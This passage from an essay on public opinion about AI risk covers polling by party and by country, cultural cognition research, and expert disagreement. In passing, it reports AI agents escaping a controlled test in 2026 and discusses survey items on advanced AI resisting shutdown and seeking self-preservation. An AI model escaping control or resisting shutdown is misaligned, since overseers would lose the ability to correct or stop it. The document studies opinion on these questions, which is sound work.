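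The case for concrete messages does not depend on changing minds about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues argue roughly as follows:

1. Governments seldom resist a powerful industry on an issue that voters rank low.
2. Voters raise an issue's rank when it touches their own lives, as with reports of teenagers who killed themselves after talking to chatbots. Online searches for "AI regulation" had been near zero until such reports in August 2025.
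3. This pressure can lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers.
4. The same rules and institutions can then help to prevent a catastrophe.

They compare this to the way worries about air quality, wildlife and energy merged into a single environmental movement. They also admit that the pressure could produce only shallow measures, such as age limits on chatbots.

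The fourth step is the weakest. Testing whether a chatbot gives a distressed teenager dangerous advice does not show whether a more capable system would resist a shutdown. Someone has to insist on a separate test for that, and voters who joined the campaign to protect their children may consider the problem solved after the first test. Officials could insist on the second test without much public understanding, as the Montreal Protocol suggests. But an official who wanted to drop an expensive test would face little opposition, because few voters would know what it was for.

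Concrete messages about jobs and children may therefore raise AI's priority without changing how people picture the abstract danger. That may suit a campaign, but explanations of loss of control don't necessarily have to be abstract. The AI agents that escaped a controlled test in the summer of 2026 could serve as a familiar example, much as the bridging metaphor of a shield did for ozone loss. Their escape is easier to picture than extinction, and it concerns control. A listener would still need to learn why a more capable system might escape and then be impossible to stop. A researcher could test whether she had learned this by asking her to explain it several weeks later.

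## Why have political groups and countries moved apart?

Even a clear explanation of AI risk may not move everyone in the same direction. One possible reason is cultural cognition, which *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Braman, Kahan and colleagues, 2008) describes as people's tendency to judge how dangerous something is by whether their values lead them to admire it or disapprove of it. If the theory is right, a balanced article about AI could leave its readers further apart than before.

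The theory places people on two scales. One runs from hierarchs, who accept differences in rank, to egalitarians, who want to reduce them. The other runs from individualists, who want people to look after themselves, to communitarians, who put the group first. According to the theory, individualists dismiss the dangers of technology because accepting them would justify restrictions on business, and hierarchs dismiss them because talk of danger sounds like an attack on the people in charge. Egalitarians and communitarians associate industry with inequality or selfishness, so they readily believe its products are harmful.

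### One text, opposite reactions

In December 2006, Braman and colleagues tested the theory on nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules. In some polls, 80% of Americans had heard little or nothing about it. Of the 1,862 people in the experiment, about 1,500 read only a short definition. The other 350 or so also read one paragraph about possible benefits, such as better treatments for disease, and one about possible risks, such as breathing in harmful particles. Everyone then said whether the benefits or the risks were greater.

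*Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (*Nature Nanotechnology*, 2009) found that people who read the text split along cultural lines. Compared with similar people who had read only the definition, hierarchical individualists tended to become more favourable to nanotechnology and egalitarian communitarians less favourable. If people had simply learned from the text, they should all have moved in roughly the same direction.

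The experiment also casts doubt on the idea that familiarity makes people like a technology. People who already knew about nanotechnology saw it more favourably, but Braman and colleagues concluded that these people's values had probably led them both to like it and to read about it. The same problem arises when pollsters compare people who use AI with people who don't.

The size of the split is uncertain, because dividing 350 readers into four cultural types leaves fewer than 90 in each on average. AI is also a difficult case for the theory, which predicts that hierarchs and individualists, who in the United States are mostly Republicans, will dismiss technological dangers. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025) reports that in 2021 and 2023 Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI. The theory could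 account for this if many Republicans then saw technology companies as allies of the left, which may be true. But it doesn't predict much if researchers can tell which group a technology offends only after they have seen the polls.

### How the American parties changed places

Pew's question about AI in daily life provides the longest record of views by party. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) gives most of the figures before 2026, and Roser gives the 2026 figures. Pew counts independents who lean towards a party with that party.

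| More concerned than excited about AI | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 31% | About 46% |
| Summer 2023 | 46% | 59% |
| June 2025 | 51% | 50% |
| June 2026 | 56% | 49% |

Democrats and Republicans both became more concerned between 2021 and 2023, by similar amounts. Since then, concern has risen by 10 points among Democrats and fallen by 10 among Republicans. These changes cancelled out, which is why Pew's figure for all Americans was 52% in both 2023 and 2026.

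The present gap therefore opened after June 2025. If each party makes up about half of Pew's sample, the 7-point difference in 2026 has a margin of error of 3 or 4 points, so it is probably real. A study by Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decision-making, found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern about AI. Travis M., who wrote the technical report, dates the data to October 2025. The study's finding suggests that the gap opened in late 2025 or early 2026, though Pew and Clearer Thinking asked different questions.

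Pew published its 2026 party figures on 16 September, during the public argument about slowing AI down, but it interviewed people in June. September's warnings and President Trump's dismissal of them as a hoax therefore cannot have caused the gap between the parties.

In YouGov's polls, concern about AI causing human extinction rose by 19 points among liberals between 2023 and September 2026, to 61%, but barely changed among conservatives, at 44%. Part of this gap may have existed by early 2026, when 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans told YouGov they were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race.

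The size of the partisan gap depends on the question. A Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in early June by Konduparty (2026) found that 61% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans worried about someone in their household losing a job to AI. In August, Democrats and Republicans were equally likely to tell the same pollster that AI was bad for humanity, but by December a 13-point gap had appeared on that question. Democrats may have become worried about their jobs first and formed a general opinion of AI later.

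### Party leaders, AI companies or chatbots?

People who know little about an issue often take a cue from a politician they trust. In a 2017 experiment, the political scientists Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told some Americans that Donald Trump supported a liberal policy and others that he supported a conservative one. Republicans tended to favor whichever policy they were told he supported.

Leaders have given cues about AI. The Washington Times (2026) links the parties' diverging views of AI companies to the administration's support for rapid AI development and deregulation. In the Axios Harris poll it describes, Republicans and Democrats had roughly the same opinion of AI companies in 2024, but by 2026 Democrats had almost no favourable view of them.

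Republicans and Democrats switched positions on trusting the government to deal with AI even earlier than they did on concern about AI. According to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively in 2024, when Joe Biden was president. By February 2026 the figures were 61% and 74%. The reversal had already happened by March 2025, two months after Trump took office. Anderson and Bishop report that, on a slightly different question, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats then trusted the United States to regulate AI.

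This order of events fits the idea that the change of president eventually changed how people felt about AI, because the same technology seems more dangerous when someone you distrust is in charge of it. Democrats still had faith in regulation itself, since 54% trusted the European Union to regulate AI, more than trusted the United States to do so. The parties also largely agreed about what the government was failing to do. In a 2025 survey described in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of data on AI, 45% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans thought federal regulation would not go far enough.

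Cues from leaders don't fully explain the divide. Nearly all of the fall in Republican concern had happened by June 2025, and some of it may have come before Trump returned to office. Conservatives were as worried about extinction in September 2026 as in 2023, even though the president was calling such warnings a hoax. He may have kept their worry from rising as it did among liberals, but polls can't show what conservatives would have thought otherwise.

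Distrust of AI companies is a good explanation for why Americans in general are worried. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 74% of respondents said they had little or no trust in the leaders of these companies, and more than half of that group had none. But distrust this widespread can explain a gap between the parties only if it grew more in one party than in the other, and it did. Pew found that the share with little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans between 2024 and 2026, and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats.

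It is harder to tell whether dislike of AI or distrust of the people who make it came first. Someone who dislikes AI will probably also say she distrusts its makers, so the two questions may partly measure the same feeling. The change of government could also have changed both answers, for instance if Democrats came to see AI companies as allies of the administration.

Differences in AI use explain very little of the political gap. In March 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 18% of very liberal Americans used AI regularly, compared with 28% of very conservative Americans. Heavy users in the Annenberg survey were 25 points less likely than non-users to expect AI to harm the country. Even if AI use caused that whole difference, 10 points more regular use would lower the share of pessimists by only 2.5 points (0.10 × 25). Pew's 2025 figures, as the AI Index reports them, show the opposite pattern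 of use, with 33% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans interacting with AI at least several times a day.

The change of government is therefore the most plausible main cause, whether it worked through leaders' statements or through distrust of whoever held power. But knowing a person's politics still does little to predict their concern about AI. Someone who guessed that every Democrat was more concerned than excited, and that no Republican was, would have been right about 54% of the time in June 2026, compared with 50% by chance. In Clearer Thinking's statistical model, politics and other personal characteristics together explained only 8% of the differences in how concerned people were.

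### Why are parts of Asia more hopeful?

Countries differ more than American parties do. The polling firm Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries for its 2025 AI Monitor. Overall, 59% agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, and 52% said such products made them nervous. The AI Index reports that North Americans and Europeans were generally less excited and more nervous than people elsewhere. Excitement was highest in China and Indonesia, where fewer than half of people were nervous. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports a similar pattern in Pew's survey of 37 countries, with concern especially widespread in high-income countries.

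Agreement bias doesn't seem to explain the differences between countries. Ipsos asks people whether they agree with a series of statements, and people in some countries may be more inclined to agree with whatever they are asked. But people who agree with everything would also agree that AI makes them nervous, and most Chinese and Indonesian respondents didn't.

Trust in government is a better explanation. When Ipsos asked whether people trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, 81% did in Singapore, 76% in Indonesia, 73% in Malaysia and 70% in Thailand. The average was 54%, and the United States came last with 31%. People have reason to worry less about a powerful technology if they expect the authorities to control it. American opinion offers some support for this, because each party's supporters became more worried about AI as they lost confidence in the government, or less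 worried as they gained it.

However, trust in government and optimism about AI don't always go together. Only 32% of people in Japan trusted their government on AI, but the AI Index lists Japan among the countries where more than 60% expected AI to create more jobs than it destroys. In India, where 65% trusted the government, nervousness about AI rose by 14 points in a single year, the largest rise of any country. Both trust and optimism could also come from something else, such as people having watched their living standards rise along with new technology for decades. In some countries, people may be reluctant to tell a pollster that they distrust the government.

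Some of the difference depends on who answers the surveys. The AI Index warns about this when describing another online study, in which the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries. More than 80% of employees in India, China and Nigeria said they regularly used AI at work, compared with about half in most of North America and Europe. Yet data on whole populations show that people in richer countries use AI more. The results probably conflict because online surveys in poorer countries mostly reach educated people in cities. Nigerian respondents, for example, were far more urban and better educated than Nigerians in general.

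The researchers at Melbourne found that the differences between countries remained after they adjusted for age and education. That adjustment helps, but a Lagos office worker who fills in online surveys may still differ from other educated Nigerians in ways nobody measured. Ipsos probably has a similar problem in countries such as Indonesia and India. Unrepresentative samples can't explain the optimism in Singapore, a rich city where almost everybody is online.

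None of this shows what people in Asia think about losing control of AI. Ipsos asked about "products and services", which would make most people think of translation apps and online shopping. An Indonesian who is excited about those might be as worried as an American that AI could cause human extinction, or might never have heard the argument that it could.

### The public and the experts

Pew's 2025 report on the public and AI experts compared 5,410 American adults with 1,013 experts, all questioned in 2024. To count as an expert, a person had to live in the United States, have written for or presented at an AI conference in 2023 or 2024, and do work related to AI. The AI Index gives the share in each group who expected AI to have a positive effect over the next 20 years:

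| Effect of AI on ... | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 44% | 84% |
| How people do their jobs | 23% | 73% |
| The economy | 21% | 69% |
| School education | 24% | 61% |
| Personal relationships | 7% | 22% |
| The news people get | 10% | 18% |
| Elections | 9% | 11% |

Experts and the public came close to agreeing only about news and elections, where hardly anyone in either group was hopeful. Experts were less likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs (39%, compared with 64% of the public), but more likely to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers (62%, compared with 33%).

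Knowing less is only one possible reason the public is gloomier about AI than experts are. People who expect AI to do harm are less likely to make a career of it, and people who work in AI benefit from its success. The two groups may also disagree about values. An expert who expects AI to make the economy grow and a cashier who expects to lose her job could both be right.

Experts are calmer about AI than the public even though they expect faster progress. The Forecasting Research Institute asked both groups for 68 forecasts about AI, and the AI Index reports that experts consistently expected faster progress. For example, the typical expert thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030, while the public expected 10%. (The Index's summary puts the experts' figure at 80%, but its detailed results show that this is a mistake.) The public is still much more pessimistic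 than experts on most of Pew's questions, which suggests that underestimating exponential growth is not the main thing keeping people calm about AI.

#### Where experts disagree with each other

"The experts" have no common view on existential risk. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, notes that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, considers it effectively zero. To find out what lies behind such differences, Field asked 111 people with training or experience in machine learning how far they agreed with nine statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These five are the most relevant here:

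| Statement, shortened | All who agreed | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
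| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |

The groups differed little on whether advanced AI will try to preserve itself, but much more on whether people could always switch it off. If that is the main disagreement, a member of the public who thinks engineers could switch it off is not making a beginner's mistake, because about a third of these experts agree.

The least worried experts knew the least about research on AI safety. Sixty-three per cent of all respondents knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that a system with almost any goal will seek resources and resist being switched off. The least worried experts may therefore have rejected the argument that AI could cause extinction without knowing one of its main steps. But people who are already worried are more likely to read about safety, just as people who liked technology were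 more likely to read about nanotechnology. The most worried experts also knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so each group could say the other was poorly informed.

Only about a tenth of the people Field emailed responded, and about ten of the 111 respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship in Cambridge. The percentages are weak evidence of what AI experts in general believe, but better evidence that well-trained people can disagree about the same steps of the argument as everyone else.

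### Does more concern mean more understanding?

Since 2023, Democrats' and Republicans' concern about AI has moved by 10 points in opposite directions, although both have seen AI develop in the same country. They probably heard different news, or drew different conclusions from the same news. The split is unlikely to reflect a change in understanding, because that would mean one party learned about AI while the other forgot what it knew.

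People can rationally move in opposite directions after hearing the same statement. Suppose Denise and her neighbour both put the chance of extinction from AI at 3%, and then hear the president call the danger a hoax. Denise distrusts the president and thinks he would be twice as likely to say this if the danger were real as if it weren't, because he would want to protect the industry. Her estimate should rise to about 6%. The neighbour trusts the president and thinks he would be half as likely to say it if the danger were real, so the neighbour's estimate should fall to about 1.5%. Both have reasoned correctly from their beliefs about the president, though neither has learned anything about how AI could escape human control.

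The 19-point rise in concern about extinction among liberals could have happened this way. It could also have happened because many liberals read the argument and found it convincing, while conservatives read it less often or were less persuaded. Respondents would give YouGov the same answers in either case. For the same reason, the fall in concern among Republicans doesn't show that they understand AI less than they did in 2023.

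The rise in concern between 2021 and 2023 is more likely to reflect learning. Concern rose by similar amounts among Democrats and Republicans, as one would expect if both were reacting to what the new chatbots could do. But alarming headlines that reached both parties could have had the same effect.
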